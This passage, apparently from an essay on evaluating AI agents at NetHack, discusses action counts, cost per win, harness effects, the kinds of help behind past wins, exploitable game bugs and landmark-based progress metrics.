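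Some useful actions take no turns, such as SWAGGINZZZ's walks into the wall, but an action count includes them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* counts actions on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, and reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the median tested person on 96% of levels. In NetHack, though, the count would depend on whether a command such as "travel to the stairs" is treated as one action or as one for each step of the walk.

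Cost matters too, and it is easiest to compare as the cost per win:

cost per win = average cost per game ÷ win rate

To use invented prices, an agent that costs $500 a game and wins 10% of the time costs $5,000 per win, while one that costs $1,000 a game and wins half the time costs $2,000. The cost per win has to include the games the agent lost, and it should include the cost of building any tools the agent built for the test.

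The harness can matter as much as the model. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with a standard harness that let it carry forward notes of its choice. It scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and shortened long conversations. The harness probably also explains part of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win and its much weaker games on the BALROG leaderboard.

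The programs that have won NetHack had very different kinds of help:

| Program | What it could use | What it did after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| BotHack, 2015 | The unmodified game and black pudding farming | Started a new game |
| SWAGGINZZZ, 2019 | A private copy of the game with its hidden information, and a person for the first six minutes | Retried the same phase |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Its own tools and notes, and the game's source code | Started a new game |
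| Antithesis, 2026 | A search system and AI agents | Tried another path on the same seed |

Access to the source code seems fair in a comparison with experts, since Ryan and colleagues describe reading it as practically a rite of passage for enthusiasts. Access to the hidden state of the game in progress is much more powerful, because the player can see where the trap doors are instead of only knowing how they work. Researchers who report a win should therefore say which of these the agent had, how many games it played, and whether it could continue after dying, as the Gemini agents in Minecraft could.

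Even a real win on a public server may rely on a bug. Thacker reported in August 2026 that a flaw involving the size of the terminal window had let players duplicate items on a major server, including charged wands of wishing. The server's developer has since fixed it. An agent with a supply of wishes would find the game far easier, and its win would still be an ascension. Researchers can catch much of this by keeping a complete record of each game and checking how the agent won. Hardfought saved a record of GPT-6 Astra's winning game, and Kenny published all three runs.

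### What landmarks are still good for

A win rate counts a game lost on level 1 the same as one lost on the Astral Plane, a few steps from the final altar. Landmarks show where the games ended, which developers need to know to improve the agent.

Suppose two agents each play 100 games and win ten of them:

| Games that reached | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 95 | 30 |
| The Castle | 60 | 24 |
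| The Amulet | 12 | 12 |
| Ascension | 10 | 10 |

Agent A reaches Delphi in 95 games out of 100, so improving its early play would hardly help. It loses most of its games between the Castle and the Amulet, and would win about 20 games if it got from one to the other twice as often. Agent B usually dies before Delphi. It would win about 20 games if it reached Delphi twice as often and did as well from there as before.

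For example, according to NetHackWiki's *Demonia*, the bot Demonia reached the Castle's entrance in February 2015 but had no code for getting in. A win count would have recorded only another loss, while the landmark showed the bot's programmer what to write next.

The turn on which an agent reaches each landmark is also useful. A character that first arrives at Delphi on turn 25,000 has probably spent a long time camping, while one that arrives on turn 800 at experience level 1 has been diving. Long gaps can also mean a program is stuck. Demonia once spent thousands of turns on a single level, repeatedly searching its walls and corridors for a hidden way forward.

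Landmarks are still the better way to compare weaker agents. Suppose one agent wins 1% of its games and another 0.1%. After 100 games each, there is a 37% chance that the better agent has no wins, and the results are very unlikely to separate the two clearly. If the same agents reach Delphi in 60% and 30% of games, 100 games each will almost always show which is ahead. Similarly, the November tournament has "Lesser" trophies for people who can't yet win with every kind of character, which require them to complete the Gnomish Mines and Sokoban instead.

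As agents improve, deeper landmarks become more useful for comparing them. Reaching Delphi reveals little about agents that nearly always get there, but reaching the Castle can now distinguish between strong ones.

Reporting each landmark separately is safer than weighting landmarks by how hard people find them, because programs can get stuck in unexpected places. Antithesis' *What's the hardest part of the original NES Castlevania?* describes a search that easily got through the game's first five stages, then stalled at three moving crushers in the sixth. The company adds that a five-year-old could understand the crushers and would probably get past them.
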